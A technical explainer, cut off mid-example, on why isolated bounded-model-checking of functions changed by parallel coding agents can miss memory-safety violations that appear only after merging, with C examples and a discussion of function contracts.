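# Checking code changes from several agents together: why separate checks of each function miss safety violations

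## Code changes from several agents and how they are checked

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that reads a software project, edits its source code and runs its tests with little human help. Several agents can work on the same project at once. Each starts from the same version of the code, edits its own copy and submits a change. A person or another agent then combines the changes into one program. Each change is usually checked on its own before it goes in, but it is harder to tell what those checks establish about the combined program, because one agent may have rewritten a function that another agent's new code calls.

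### Separate copies of one repository

Agents usually get their copies from git, a version-control system. A git repository holds a project's files and their history, a chain of saved versions called commits. A branch is a separate line of commits. A worktree is a separate folder for editing one branch, so two agents in two worktrees cannot overwrite each other's files. When an agent finishes, it commits its edits, and a merge then combines its branch with the main one. On the hosting site GitHub, the merge usually begins with a pull request, a proposal that others can read and test before they accept it.

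Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built CAID, a system that follows this pattern. A manager agent builds a graph of the dependencies between parts of the program and assigns only work whose dependencies are already in the main branch. Several "engineer" agents (four, in the experiments on writing Python libraries) then work in parallel, each in its own worktree. The manager prefers to divide the work by file, but can divide it by function when one file holds many unwritten functions. Before committing, an engineer runs the tests that import or refer to the files it modified and fixes any failures. If git cannot merge the commit into the main branch, the engineer that made it fetches the latest main version, resolves the conflict and resubmits. The manager does not review each change in detail, so checking at that stage depends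 largely on tests that the engineer ran in its own copy.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends much the same routine for Anthropic's coding agent. Each session gets its own branch and worktree, and a separate session or a human then reviews and merges the completed units. Such parallel work is common. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) found agents' pull requests open at the same time in 40.2% of the 2,807 repositories they examined.

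In this report, a *change* is a new version of one function, proposed by one agent. A *batch* is a set of changes by different agents to be added to the program together. Two runs of the same product count as two agents if neither sees the other's edits.

### Three levels of conflict

Worktrees keep the agents' edits apart while the agents work, but do not check that the edits fit together. *Claim Plane* (2026) starts from this problem and proposes that agents declare their planned changes before writing any code. Xu and colleagues sort the ways edits can fail to fit together into three levels.

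At the first level, git cannot merge the text. It compares both versions with their latest common ancestor. It stops when both agents have edited the same lines, or when one has deleted a file that the other edited, because it has no rule for choosing between the changes. These conflicts take time to resolve, but nobody can overlook them.

At the second level, the text merges but the program does not build. Suppose one agent adds a required parameter to a function, changing `area(w)` to `area(w, h)`, while another agent, working from the old version, adds a line that calls `area(3)`. Each version compiles alone, but the merged version does not because the new call doesn't match the new definition. This protection depends on the language. Python does not compare calls with definitions before the program runs, so the same mismatch can go unnoticed until the call is executed.

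At the third level, the program builds but behaves wrongly. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a service that keeps prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache, a store of recently read prices, and changes the existing update function to remove a price from the cache whenever that price changes. Agent B, who has not seen the cache, adds a function for bulk updates that writes straight to the database. When somebody reads an item's price, 100, the cache keeps a copy. If a bulk update then lowers the price to 80 in the database, the next reader still gets 100 from the cache. Each change was correct in the agent's own copy of the program, because B's copy had no cache and every write in A's copy went through the old update function. Git reports no conflict, because the two agents edited different lines.

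*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that older research on merging treats syntactic conflicts as a separate level. Three levels are enough here, since git exposes conflicts at the first and the build often exposes those at the second. Detecting conflicts at the third requires some statement of what the program should do.

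### Safety properties, contracts and stubs

A *safety property* is a condition that must hold in every execution. For the price service, it could be `assert(get_price(k) == db[k])`, which requires that a reader get the price in the database, whatever happened before. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes a safety property as requiring that something bad never happens, and a liveness property as requiring that something good eventually happens. A finite run that ends in a bad state is enough to refute a safety property, but not a liveness property.

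Many safety properties concern memory. For example, `assert(0 <= i && i < 16)` before a write to position `i` of a sixteen-element array checks that the write stays within the array, which C does not enforce by itself. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) shows a short program that reads a user's name into such an array. A sixteen-character name leaves no room for the marker that ends the text, so when the program prints the name, it continues into neighbouring memory and prints a password too. If the name is longer, the program also writes past the end of the array.

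Most functions rely on others. The *callee* is the function that another function calls, and the *caller* is the one that makes the call. Kani's *Function Contracts*, a design document for a checker of Rust programs, uses a small division function as its example. In simplified notation the callee is

`my_div(a, b) { return a / b; }`

and a caller might use it to pick an item about a third of the way along a non-empty list `v`:

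`pick(v) { return v[my_div(len(v) - 1, 3)]; }`

A *contract* states what passes between the two. Its precondition is what callers must ensure, and its postcondition is what they may rely on in return:

`requires b != 0; ensures result <= a`

A *stub* is a stand-in for the callee that may return any value its postcondition allows. When Kani builds one from a contract, the stand-in also checks the precondition:

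`my_div(a, b) { assert(b != 0); return any r where r <= a; }`

The stub may return any value from 0 to `a` without doing the division. A caller that is safe with all of these values is also safe with the real quotient. For unsigned numbers, `pick` is safe with all of them because every number from 0 to `len(v) - 1` is a valid position in the list.

Programmers and language models often leave contracts unwritten. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, adapt an example from an AI-generated operating system. The function `read_u32(p)` assembles a number from the four bytes that begin at memory address `p`. It is safe only if all four bytes are readable, a requirement written nowhere in the function. When a checker examines the function alone, with only the precondition that `p` is not null, it finds a failure in which `p` points to fewer than four readable bytes. No call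 inside the example program supplies such an address. If the precondition instead requires four readable bytes, the function passes, and its callers become responsible for meeting that requirement. The result therefore depends on what the check assumes about the surrounding code.

That dependence is the reason for the last two definitions. Suppose one agent proposes a new `pick` and another a new `my_div`. An *isolated check* examines one changed function and leaves every function it calls in its old version, or replaces it with a stub:

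`check(pick_new, my_div_old)` or `check(pick_new, my_div_stub)`

A *joint check* examines the program with all changes of the batch in place:

`check(pick_new, my_div_new)`

### Bounded model checking

Either kind of check can be a run of tests or an exhaustive search by *bounded model checking* (BMC). BMC looks for any execution, up to a fixed length, that breaks a safety property. It turns the search into a logical formula that a solver then checks. Researchers introduced BMC in 1999, and its first successes were in computer chip design.

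The standard formula treats the program as a system that moves from state to state. A state is a snapshot: the values of all variables and the point that the execution has reached. For executions of up to k steps the formula is

```
I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))
```

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The first part, I(s₀), requires s₀ to be a state in which the program can start. Each T(sᵢ,sᵢ₊₁) requires that one step of the program leads from the one state to the next, so the k copies of T together force s₀ to sₖ to be a genuine execution. P is the safety property, and the bracket at the end requires it to be false in at least one of the states. The formula therefore describes a *violation*. A solution is an execution that goes wrong.

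Biere and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that share a resource and must never use it at the same time. A state consists of two bits, one for each process, and a 1 means that the process is using the resource. The system starts in 00, and the forbidden state is 11. They then add a faulty step from 10 to 11 and set k to 2. The sequence 00, 10, 11 satisfies the formula because it begins in the starting state, each step is one that the faulty system can take, and the last state is forbidden. With k set to 1, the formula would have had no solution, since no single step leads from 00 to 11, and the check would have missed the fault.

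Some tools check only the last state of each execution and raise the bound k one step at a time. *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) describes this variant for hardware. It finds the same violations as checking every state, because earlier rounds have already checked the shorter executions.

For software, the tool has to derive the formula from source code. CBMC, the checker for C that Kroening and colleagues describe, first reduces the program to a few kinds of instruction, such as assignments, conditional jumps and calls. It also adds a starting routine that gives arbitrary values to the parameters of the function being checked. Next it removes the loops. With an *unwinding bound* of 5, it replaces `while (c) { body }` with five nested copies of `if (c) { body … }`, and it treats recursive calls in a similar way. Here k usually means the unwinding bound, the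 number of times the checker follows a loop or recursive call, rather than the number of single steps. If the bound is too low, the checker can miss faults, and if it is too high, the formula can become too large to solve. CBMC then gives each variable a new name at every assignment, so that `y = x; y = -x;` becomes y₁ = x and y₂ = −x. This turns the loop-free program into a set of equations, each with a condition specifying the branch where it applies. CBMC adds the negated property to these equations and passes the result to a solver. A SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables, so the tool first breaks numbers into bits; an SMT solver can also reason directly about things such as arithmetic and arrays.

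A function that computes an absolute value returns `-x` if `x < 0` and `x` otherwise. The property is that no arithmetic result falls outside the range of the number type. Simplified, the formula is true when x < 0 and −x does not fit into 32 bits. The solver finds that the formula is *satisfiable*, which means that some values make it true, and returns x = −2147483648. This is the smallest 32-bit integer, and its positive counterpart is one larger than the largest. CBMC uses the solution to reconstruct a *counterexample*, which consists of the concrete input and the steps that lead to the violation. If the formula is *unsatisfiable*, no values make it true, so no execution within the bound breaks the property.

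In a test, by contrast, the tester picks inputs, say −5, 0 and 7, runs the function on each and looks at the results. All three runs would pass here, as would nearly any other selection, because only one value out of more than four billion triggers the fault. In Kani, the code for the two methods looks similar. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's harness, the short piece of code that sets up a check, as a unit test over all possible inputs. Instead of `gcd(12, 18)`, the developer writes `gcd(x, y)` with `x` and `y` left open, and adds the assumption that both are positive.

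Even an exhaustive search checks only the properties someone has specified. When Kroening and colleagues ran CBMC on the absolute-value function without enabling the overflow check, it reported a successful verification because it found no conditions to verify. A contradictory assumption has a similar effect because it excludes every execution, so no check can fail.

### Tools for C, Rust and Java

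CBMC is the standard bounded model checker for C. Kani covers Rust by translating Rust programs into CBMC's intermediate language, and JBMC (2025) applies the same engine to Java bytecode, the compiled form of Java programs. ESBMC grew out of the same code base as CBMC, but its developers replaced nearly all of that code and built the tool around SMT solvers (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC*). According to its project page, ESBMC accepts C, C++, Rust, Python and several other languages, and has a front end for Java and Kotlin.

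These tools already run in everyday development. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook et al., 2026) describes a campaign in which Kani, ESBMC and other verifiers check that library in continuous integration, which runs checks automatically after each code revision. Delmas and colleagues count more than 16,000 harnesses per code change for Kani alone.

Kani checks each of those harnesses separately. It builds a formula from the code of the functions that the harness reaches, and can replace a callee's code with a contract. A pass therefore applies only to the code and contracts in that formula. When two agents work in separate worktrees, the formula for `pick_new` contains the old `my_div` or a stub, and the formula for `my_div_new` need not contain `pick` at all. An *inter-agent violation*, a breach of a safety property that appears only when changes by different agents are combined,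 may thus be outside every formula the solver has examined, even if each changed function has passed its own check.

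## Two changes that are safe alone and unsafe together

Two short C functions are enough to produce an inter-agent violation. They share an array of 16 cells, numbered 0 to 15:

```c
int a[16];

int pick(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return 0;
    if (x > 7) return 7;
    return x;
}

void place(int x) {
    a[pick(x)] = 1;
}
```

`pick` clamps its input to the range from 0 to 7, so it returns 0 for negative numbers and 7 for anything above 7. `place` then writes a 1 to the array cell whose number `pick` returned. The safety property is that every write stays within the array. The old program satisfies it with a margin of eight cells, since it never touches cells 8 to 15.

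Suppose two agents separately try to use more of the array. Agent A widens the clamp by changing the second line of `pick` to `if (x > 15) return 15;`. Agent B spaces out the writes by changing the line in `place` to `a[2 * pick(x)] = 1;`. The edits are on different lines, and neither changes a parameter or return type, so git merges them without a conflict and the result compiles.

| `pick` | `place` | Highest cell written | Safe? |
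|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 7 | yes |
| agent A's | old | 15 | yes |
| old | agent B's | 2 × 7 = 14 | yes |
| agent A's | agent B's | 2 × 15 = 30 | no |

Agent A's change is safe as long as `place` uses the number unchanged. Agent B's is safe as long as `pick` never returns more than 7. Each condition holds in that agent's own copy of the program, but both fail in the merged program.

Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018), in *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges*, give an even smaller case. Two developers fix the same bug by adding 1 to a variable, each at a different place in the code. A text-based merge tool keeps both lines without warning, and the merged program adds 2. Their proposed criterion, semantic conflict-freedom, compares outputs and needs no safety property. Wherever one developer's version gives a different output from the original program, the merged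 program must match that version's output.

If the cell number counts as the output, this criterion also detects the conflict in the array example. For x = 20, the original program writes to cell 7, agent A's version to cell 15 and agent B's to cell 14. No merged program can match both agents' versions, so the changes conflict. For x up to 7, agent A's version behaves like the original, and the merged program writes where agent B's version does, as the criterion requires. The conflict begins at x = 8. A merge that met the criterion for every input would be safe here, because it would write only to cells that the original or one agent's version writes to.

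### Three isolated checks of agent B's function

Agent B's worktree contains the new `place` and the old `pick`. When a bounded model checker checks `place` there, it must replace the call to `pick` with something, and its verdict depends on the replacement.

The loosest choice is a stub that may return any integer. The CProver manual's *Nondeterminism* page, part of the documentation for CBMC and its companion tools, recommends such stubs for parts of a program that are not under examination. A tighter stub may return any integer from 0 to 7:

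```c
int pick(int x) { return nondet_int(); }      /* any integer */

int pick(int x) {                             /* 0 to 7 only */
    int r = nondet_int();
    __CPROVER_assume(0 <= r && r <= 7);
    return r;
}
```

CBMC considers every possible value of `nondet_int()`, and the assumption then discards the executions in which `r` falls outside the range. Kroening and colleagues use the same method to build a function that returns a number from 1 to 100. The remaining option is to inline the old `pick`, so that the checker analyses its actual code at the call.

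| What stands for `pick` | Old `place` | Agent B's `place` |
|---|---|---|
| stub, any integer | fails | fails |
| stub, 0 to 7 | passes | passes |
| old body, inlined | passes | passes |

With the any-integer stub, the checker can let `pick` return 8 and report a write to cell 16, or let it return −1 and report a write to cell −2. It can also report an arithmetic overflow, because doubling a number above about 1.07 billion gives a result too large for a signed 32-bit integer. CBMC has checked both array bounds and signed overflow by default since version 6, according to its reference page, Ubuntu Manpages' *cbmc*. None of these executions can happen in agent B's copy, where `pick` returns at most 7, so every report is a false alarm. The old program causes the same kind of alarm, because the old `place` also writes to cell 16 if the stub returns 16. A developer who has learned to ignore the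 failure on the old code has no reason to take it more seriously on the new code.

Loose stubs produce another kind of false alarm when a function calls the same callee twice. In `if (pick(x) == 3) a[pick(x)] = 1;` the stub may return 3 for the comparison and 20 for the write, although the real `pick` always returns the same value for the same input. The CProver manual describes a stub that avoids this by returning the same arbitrary value for equal inputs. Using that stub makes no difference to `place`, which calls `pick` only once.

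The 0-to-7 stub removes the false alarms, since doubling any of its values gives at most 14. Inlining the old body also removes them, for the same reason. The inlined code is more exact, because it returns 3 for x = 3, where the stub might return 5, but `place` is safe either way. Both checks correctly pass for agent B's copy. Both also depend on the number 7, which is an assumption in the stub and part of the code in the old body. Neither 7 changes when agent A changes `pick` in another worktree.

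Tools that clear false alarms automatically can therefore remove a useful warning. Sun and colleagues built BMC-Agent, a system in which language-model agents set up and steer a bounded model checker. When a counterexample may depend on an unrealistic stub, BMC-Agent puts the real callee back, fixes the inputs to the values in the counterexample and runs the check again. In agent B's copy, the real callee is the old `pick`, which never returns 8, so this step would dismiss the report of a write to cell 16. The dismissal is correct for agent B's copy, but agent A's `pick` returns 8 for x = 8, so the merged program will make the write described in the dismissed report.

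A pass with the any-integer stub would be worth much more than the other two. Agent B could have written

```c
int i = pick(x);
if (0 <= i && i < 8) a[2 * i] = 1;
```

This version passes the check whatever number `pick` returns, so it stays safe with agent A's `pick` and with any later one that only returns a number. (If a callee might also change global variables, the stub has to allow for that too; CBMC's companion tool goto-instrument can generate stubs that do.) However, the guard means that `place` in the merged program would write nothing for x = 8 and above, which is memory-safe but probably not what either agent intended. Most code also relies on its callees to some extent, and would fail such a strict check even though it works correctly.

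Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Unit Proofing Framework for Code-level Verification*, describe the same trade-off in professional practice, where models that allow too much lead to false alarms and models that allow too little hide faults. They studied unit proofs, which are harnesses that engineers use to check one function at a time, for the embedded operating system FreeRTOS. When they put 11 known memory-safety vulnerabilities back into the code, the existing proofs exposed only five. In one of the missed cases, a developer had changed a function's parameters without updating its proof. CBMC treated the outdated call as a call to an undefined function and gave only a warning, so the check kept running without examining the updated code. CBMC's developers have since turned that warning into an error, but the error would not help with `pick` and `place`, because the old `pick`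 does have a body, even though the merged program will run a different one.

### Agent A's function has no array access to check

CBMC adds a bounds check for each array access, as the CProver manual's *Automatically Generating Properties* page explains. Agent A's version of `pick` contains only comparisons and return statements, so CBMC adds no bounds checks, and the overflow check has no arithmetic to examine. CBMC therefore reports success without verifying anything, as it did for the absolute-value function without the overflow check. BMC-Agent sensibly classes such empty successes as inconclusive, but it would class a check of the old `pick` the same way, so this result does not distinguish the new version from the old one.

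Checks of real programs can also leave out the array access. In another FreeRTOS vulnerability that Amusuo and colleagues reintroduced, one function computed an out-of-bounds pointer and a different function used it. The unit proof covered the first function and replaced the second with a simplified model that did not check the pointer, and the proof passed.

Agent A could avoid the empty result by starting the check at `place`, so that the formula contains both the old `place` and the new `pick`. The formula then includes a real bounds check, which passes because the highest cell is 15. The corresponding check in Agent B's copy also passes, with a highest cell of 14. Both agents could therefore verify everything in their own worktrees, for every input, and still produce an unsafe program when their changes are combined. Inlining more functions or running a larger search in either copy would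 not reveal the problem.

### The joint formula

A joint check puts agent A's `pick` and agent B's `place` into one formula. Let r be the number that `pick` returns and i the cell that `place` writes to:

```
  ((x < 0 ∧ r = 0) ∨ (x > 15 ∧ r = 15) ∨ (0 ≤ x ≤ 15 ∧ r = x))
∧ i = 2r
∧ (i < 0 ∨ i > 15)
```

The first line is agent A's `pick`, with one case for each return statement. The second is agent B's `place`, and the third is the negated safety property. There are no loops or recursive calls, so the unwinding bound has no effect.

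The formula can be solved by hand. The first line keeps r between 0 and 15, so i lies between 0 and 30. The doubling cannot overflow, and i < 0 is impossible. The formula therefore requires i > 15, and since i is even, i must be at least 16 and r at least 8. A negative x gives r = 0, which is too small. An x from 0 to 15 gives r = x, which is large enough from 8 upwards. Any x above 15 gives r = 15, which is also large enough. The solutions are therefore exactly the inputs with x ≥ 8. For the smallest, x = 8, `pick` returns 8 and `place` writes to cell 16, the first position past the end of the array.

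A solver doesn't have to return the smallest solution, and could report x = 1000 and cell 30 instead. CBMC has an option to tidy up counterexamples, but Ubuntu Manpages describe it as a greedy heuristic, which does not guarantee a minimum. One can confirm that 8 is the smallest x by adding the condition x < 8 and running the solver again, which then reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

The formula for the isolated check with the old body differs only in its first line, which has 7 wherever the joint formula has 15. With that line, r is at most 7 and i is at most 14, so no solution exists. The isolated check of `place` therefore left out the new return values of `pick`, from 8 to 15, and the checks on agent A's side left out the doubling that `place` now does.

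Nearly half of all inputs cause a violation, whereas only one did in the absolute-value function. Suppose agent B had written a test that calls `place(20)` and then checks for a 1 in cell 14. The test would pass in agent B's copy. It would fail if someone reran it on the merged program, where the same call writes to cell 30 and leaves cell 14 empty.

### A safe pair with an unsafe member

Separate checks can also reject a change that is safe in its batch. Suppose agent A clamps to 0..31 instead, and agent B changes the write to `a[pick(x) / 2] = 1;`. Integer division in C drops the remainder, so 7 / 2 is 3 and 31 / 2 is 15.

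| `pick` | `place` | Highest cell written | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 7 | yes |
| agent A's | old | 31 | no |
| old | agent B's | 3 | yes |
| agent A's | agent B's | 15 | yes |

The check of `pick` alone still passes, because the function has no array access. A check of agent A's whole copy correctly fails, because `place(16)` writes to cell 16 there. A project that accepts only changes that pass in their own copy would reject agent A's change, even though it is safe in the batch, where the two changes together use exactly the 16 cells that exist.

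The order of merging also matters. If agent B's change is merged first, every version of the main branch is safe, with highest cells of 7, 3 and 15. If agent A's change is merged first, the main branch is unsafe until agent B's is merged.

Reverting a change can cause the same violation later. Suppose both changes are in, and a developer reverts agent B's because another feature needs the old cell numbering. The revert restores a line that was in the original program and passed every check. It passes again if the checker still uses the 0-to-7 stub, but `pick` now returns numbers up to 31, so the restored line writes past the end of the array. Like any other new version of a function, a reverted one needs to be checked against the current versions of the functions around it.

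This example also shows a limit of a general theorem about unsafe combinations. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models AI systems as sets of capabilities, with rules that produce new capabilities from old ones. A rule can require several inputs. For example, u₁ and u₂ may produce f together, though neither does alone. If f is forbidden, an agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but the two agents combined are not. The doubling example has the same form, with the wider clamp and the doubled index as the two inputs.

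Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. This holds in the model because capabilities only accumulate, so removing one can never make a forbidden one reachable. One can therefore list the smallest unsafe sets once and reject every combination that contains one of them. With code changes, a subset of a safe set can be unsafe, because a change replaces old behaviour and the new behaviour may be what keeps another change harmless. For example, the pair with the halved index is safe, but agent A's change alone is not. A list of the smallest unsafe sets would include agent A's change and wrongly reject the pair.

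The criterion of Sousa and colleagues rejects this pair too. For x = 8, the original program writes to cell 7, agent A's version to cell 8, agent B's to cell 3, and the merged program to cell 4, which matches neither agent's version. A developer may well want to look at this, since neither agent planned for cell 4. But writing to cell 4 is not a memory error, so a check of the array bounds alone would correctly accept the merged program.

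### Three changes, with every pair safe

With more than two agents, it is tempting to check the changes in pairs. That is not enough. In the next program three functions each contribute to one index, and `clamp(x, m)` limits x to the range from 0 to m:

```c
int f(int x) { return clamp(x, 3); }
int g(int y) { return clamp(y, 3); }
int h(int z) { return clamp(z, 3); }

void put(int x, int y, int z) {
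    a[f(x) + g(y) + h(z)] = 1;
}
```

Each function adds at most 3, so the highest cell is 9. Three agents now change one function each, raising its limit from 3 to 6.

| Changes in place | Highest cell written | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | yes |
| any one | 12 | yes |
| any two | 15 | yes |
| all three | 18 | no |

Seven of the eight possible combinations of the three changes are safe. Any two changes together use up the last free cell, and the third takes the index past the end, for example with 6 + 6 + 4 = 16. Tests are also less likely to find this fault than the one in `pick` and `place`, because only 10 of the 343 possible combinations of return values from the three new functions add up to more than 15. Nobody edited `put`, the only function with an array access, so a tool that examines only the changed functions would have no bounds to check.

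The same construction works for any number of changes if the array has room for all but one of the increases. Unsafe triples whose smaller combinations are all safe also occur outside constructed programs. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested triples of updates to an AI agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools in all eight combinations. They found 18 triples that were unsafe even though each update alone and each pair was safe.

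Checking every combination soon takes a lot of work, since ten changes form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all. A single joint check with all ten changes in place is enough to show whether that batch is safe, but the result applies only to that batch. If somebody drops one change afterwards, the other nine need a new check, because the dropped change may have been the one that kept the rest safe, as the halved index did.

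In the three-function program, a check of `put` with only the new `f` covers indices up to 12. A check with the new `f` and `g` covers indices up to 15, but still omits the values 4 to 6 that the new `h` can return. For a batch of any size, a check of one function needs to include the new behaviour of all the other changed functions together. It can get that behaviour from the new code itself or from contracts that the new code has to meet.

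## When separate checks add up to a proof: function contracts

Separate checks can also catch inter-agent violations, such as the one in the array example, if the functions have written contracts. Suppose the contract for `pick` required it to return a number from 0 to 7, and a checker checked every new version against that contract. Agent A's version returns 8 for x = 8, so it would fail in agent A's own worktree, before anyone had seen agent B's change. With contracts, separate checks can add up to a proof about the whole program, provided that the contracts fit together and cover everything the functions do.

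### The assume-guarantee rule

Suppose every function f has a precondition P and a postcondition Q. Computer scientists write {P} f {Q} for the claim that if P holds when f starts, Q holds when f returns. The assume-guarantee rule asks for three things from each function:

- If f starts in a state that satisfies its precondition, no safety property fails in its body, and its postcondition holds if it returns.
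- Wherever f calls another function, the callee's precondition holds at that point.
- The stub that replaces the callee in these checks allows every effect the callee can have, including changes to global variables and to memory that it reaches through pointers.

If every function meets these conditions and the program starts in a state that satisfies its main function's precondition, no execution of the whole program breaks a safety property. The method gets its name because each check assumes the callees' contracts and guarantees the function's own contract.

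Sun and colleagues give much the same conditions for replacing stubs with real callees. They add that when checks are bounded, the check of the callee must cover the executions that its callers allow. For example, a caller that passes in a list of 20 items may exceed an unwinding bound of 5.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, illustrate the rule with a function `reverse` that reverses an array by calling `swap` in a loop. The contract of `swap` requires both cells to be writable and ensures that their values are swapped. Its `assigns` clause, which lists everything the function may modify, includes only those two cells. To check `reverse`, the verifier shows that both cells are writable at each call and then assumes that their values are swapped, without analyzing the code of `swap`. Without the `assigns` clause, the verifier could not rule out changes to other cells, so it could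 not show that the array ends up reversed.

### Why the rule is sound, and what it leaves out

The rule is sound even when two functions call each other and the check of each one assumes the other's contract. The proof is by induction on the depth of a call, which is the number of levels of further calls nested inside it.

A call of depth 0 makes no further calls, so the check of the function's body covers it directly. Suppose that all calls of depth n or less respect their contracts, and take a call of f with depth n + 1. Every call that f makes has depth n or less, and the check of f has shown that the callee's precondition holds at that call. By assumption, the callee therefore breaks no safety property and returns a value that its postcondition allows. The stub could have returned the same value and had the same effects, so the check of f already covered this execution and found no violation.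 The argument also holds when f calls itself, because the depth falls with each nested call. Any violation happens after finitely many steps, when the program has nested only finitely many calls, so the argument covers every violation.

The argument does not show that a call ever returns. Suppose a program contains the same clamp twice, in `pick` and in a function called `slot`. Two agents each notice the duplication and remove it:

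```c
int pick(int x) { return slot(x); }     /* agent A */
int slot(int x) { return pick(x); }     /* agent B */
```

Each change works in its agent's own copy, where the other function still contains the clamp. Each also passes a check against the contract "returns 0 to 7", because the stub for the other function returns a number from 0 to 7. In the merged program, the two functions call each other until the program runs out of memory for nested calls. No call reaches a write to the array, so the rule's conclusion about array bounds still holds. To rule out this failure, a verifier also needs a measure of progress, such as a whole number that falls with every nested call and cannot go below zero. Lin and colleagues define a valid contract as one under which the function also terminates. For functions that call each other, proving this requires such a measure as well as matching contracts.

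### The two array functions under a contract

The old `pick` needs no precondition, and its postcondition can be that the result is between 0 and 7. The table shows which isolated checks pass under this contract and which pass if the upper limit is 15. The checks of `place` use a stub that may return any number in the range.

| Contract of `pick` | Agent A's `pick` | Old `place` | Agent B's `place` |
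|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | fails | passes | passes |
| 0 to 15 | passes | passes | fails |

Under either contract, one of the two agents' functions fails its check. The checks miss the violation only if agent A's check uses the limit 15 and agent B's uses the limit 7. Agent B's check then assumes a number from 0 to 7, but agent A's function guarantees only a number from 0 to 15.

Holding agent A to the old contract prevents this, but it also rejects a change that is harmless by itself. With the old `place`, the wider clamp only makes the program use cells that were empty before. To allow the change, agent A can weaken the contract to the range 0 to 15. All callers of `pick` then need a new check, because their earlier results relied on the stronger contract.

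This new check has to run at the merge, where agent B's `place` and the weakened contract are first combined. Agent A's worktree contains only the old `place`, which passes with the limit 15. The check is still isolated, because it uses agent B's code and a stub for `pick` but none of agent A's code. In the counterexample, the stub returns 8 and `place` writes to cell 16. The counterexample does not show which input makes the real `pick` return 8, because the stub ignores its input.

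Contracts can also conflict over what a function requires. Lin and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch. In the first, as in the array example, the callee's postcondition is too weak for the caller. In the second, the callee's precondition is needlessly strict, so a harmless call fails the check. In the third, the callee's precondition is reasonable, but the caller's own precondition is too weak to establish it. The caller then has to require more from its own callers, which may move the problem up one level.

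If every function in a batch has passed its own check for a safety property, the merged program can still break that property, but only if at least one of the following is true of it:

- A callee guarantees less than a caller's check assumed.
- A callee requires more than a caller's check established.
- A callee changes something that the caller's stub left unchanged.
- A check left out executions that the merged program can have, for example because its unwinding bound was too low.

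A mismatch does not always lead to a violation. In the example with the halved index, agent B's check may have assumed that `pick` would return at most 7. Agent A's `pick` returns up to 31, but the pair is still safe. Rechecking agent B's `place` with the limit 31 confirms this, so contracts need not reject a safe pair just because one of the changes is unsafe alone.

In the program with three functions, nobody edited `put`, but all three functions it calls have new contracts. The project has to check `put` again with all three new contracts at once, because it passes with any one or two of them.

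### How contracts fail in practice

Some functions have no contract. In Sun and colleagues' packet parser, `parse_packet` rejects packets shorter than 8 bytes, reads the first four bytes, and calls `decode_header`, which tests for 8 bytes again and reads the next four. Suppose one agent deletes the test in `decode_header` because `parse_packet` already checks the length. Another agent relaxes the test in `parse_packet` to 4 bytes, because that function reads only four bytes itself and `decode_header` has its own test. Each change is safe alone, but together they let a 4-byte packet reach `decode_header`, which reads past the end of the packet. If the first agent had written "at least 8 bytes" as a precondition of `decode_header`, the new `parse_packet` would have failed a check against it.

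A tool can infer missing contracts from existing code, but those contracts reflect the callers that existed at the time. The system that Sun and colleagues built may add a condition to a precondition if no observed caller violates that condition. In the first agent's worktree, the only caller of `decode_header` still guarantees 8 bytes, so the tool could rightly infer that precondition and pass the function, but the caller that breaks it is in another worktree. An inferred precondition is therefore safe to rely on only if somebody also checks it against every new caller in the batch.

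A contract that is too weak usually causes false alarms rather than missed faults, much like the any-integer stub. Replacing the stub with the callee's real code can reduce false alarms, but the check can then miss faults if that code changes and the check isn't rerun. Sun and colleagues' system automatically makes this replacement for small functions that are private to one file and contain no loops, memory allocation or recursion. `pick` would qualify if its author had declared it private to its file. Agent B's check would then depend on the old code of `pick` rather than on a contract, so a change to that code should trigger a new check even if the contract stays the same.

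The agent whose change is being checked may also edit the contract. Agent A could replace 7 with 15 in both the code and the contract, and its function would pass. It could also keep the old postcondition and add the precondition that x is at most 7. The checker would then ignore all larger inputs, including every input for which the new `pick` returns more than 7. Either edit can be legitimate, and checking the callers exposes the problem in both cases. With the changed postcondition, agent B's `place` writes past the array. With the added precondition, `place` fails the check because it calls `pick` with whatever x it receives.

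Lin and colleagues' system assigns one agent to each function, and only that agent may edit the function's contract. This stops several callers from rewriting the same contract in conflicting ways, but it would not stop agent A from weakening its own. The system guards against that by making the callers' agents repeat the affected checks whenever a contract changes. When Lin and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed, they kept this step because soundness depends on it.

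In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Dependable Adaptation of Evolving System Architectures*, Johnson, Sinha and colleagues (2015) designed a similar arrangement for software built from components. When a component changes, its agent verifies it again and then notifies the agent of the component that contains it. That second agent repeats its own verification with the updated result. They suggest that agents could follow other policies, such as sending a notice only when a component stops meeting its requirements. Such a policy would be risky if requirements can change along with the code. The new `pick` meets its new contract, so agent B's side would never receive a notice.

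The failure that is easiest to overlook involves shared variables. In the next program, `n` counts the cells that the program has filled, and `append` stores the result of `pick` in the next free cell:

```c
int a[16];
int n = 0;                          /* always 0 to 16 */

void append(int x) {                /* old version */
    int r = pick(x);
    if (n < 16) { a[n] = r; n = n + 1; }
}

int pick(int x) {                   /* agent A */
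    if (x < 0) return 0;
    if (x > 7) { n = 16; return 7; }
    return x;
}

void append(int x) {                /* agent B */
    if (n < 16) { int r = pick(x); a[n] = r; n = n + 1; }
}
```

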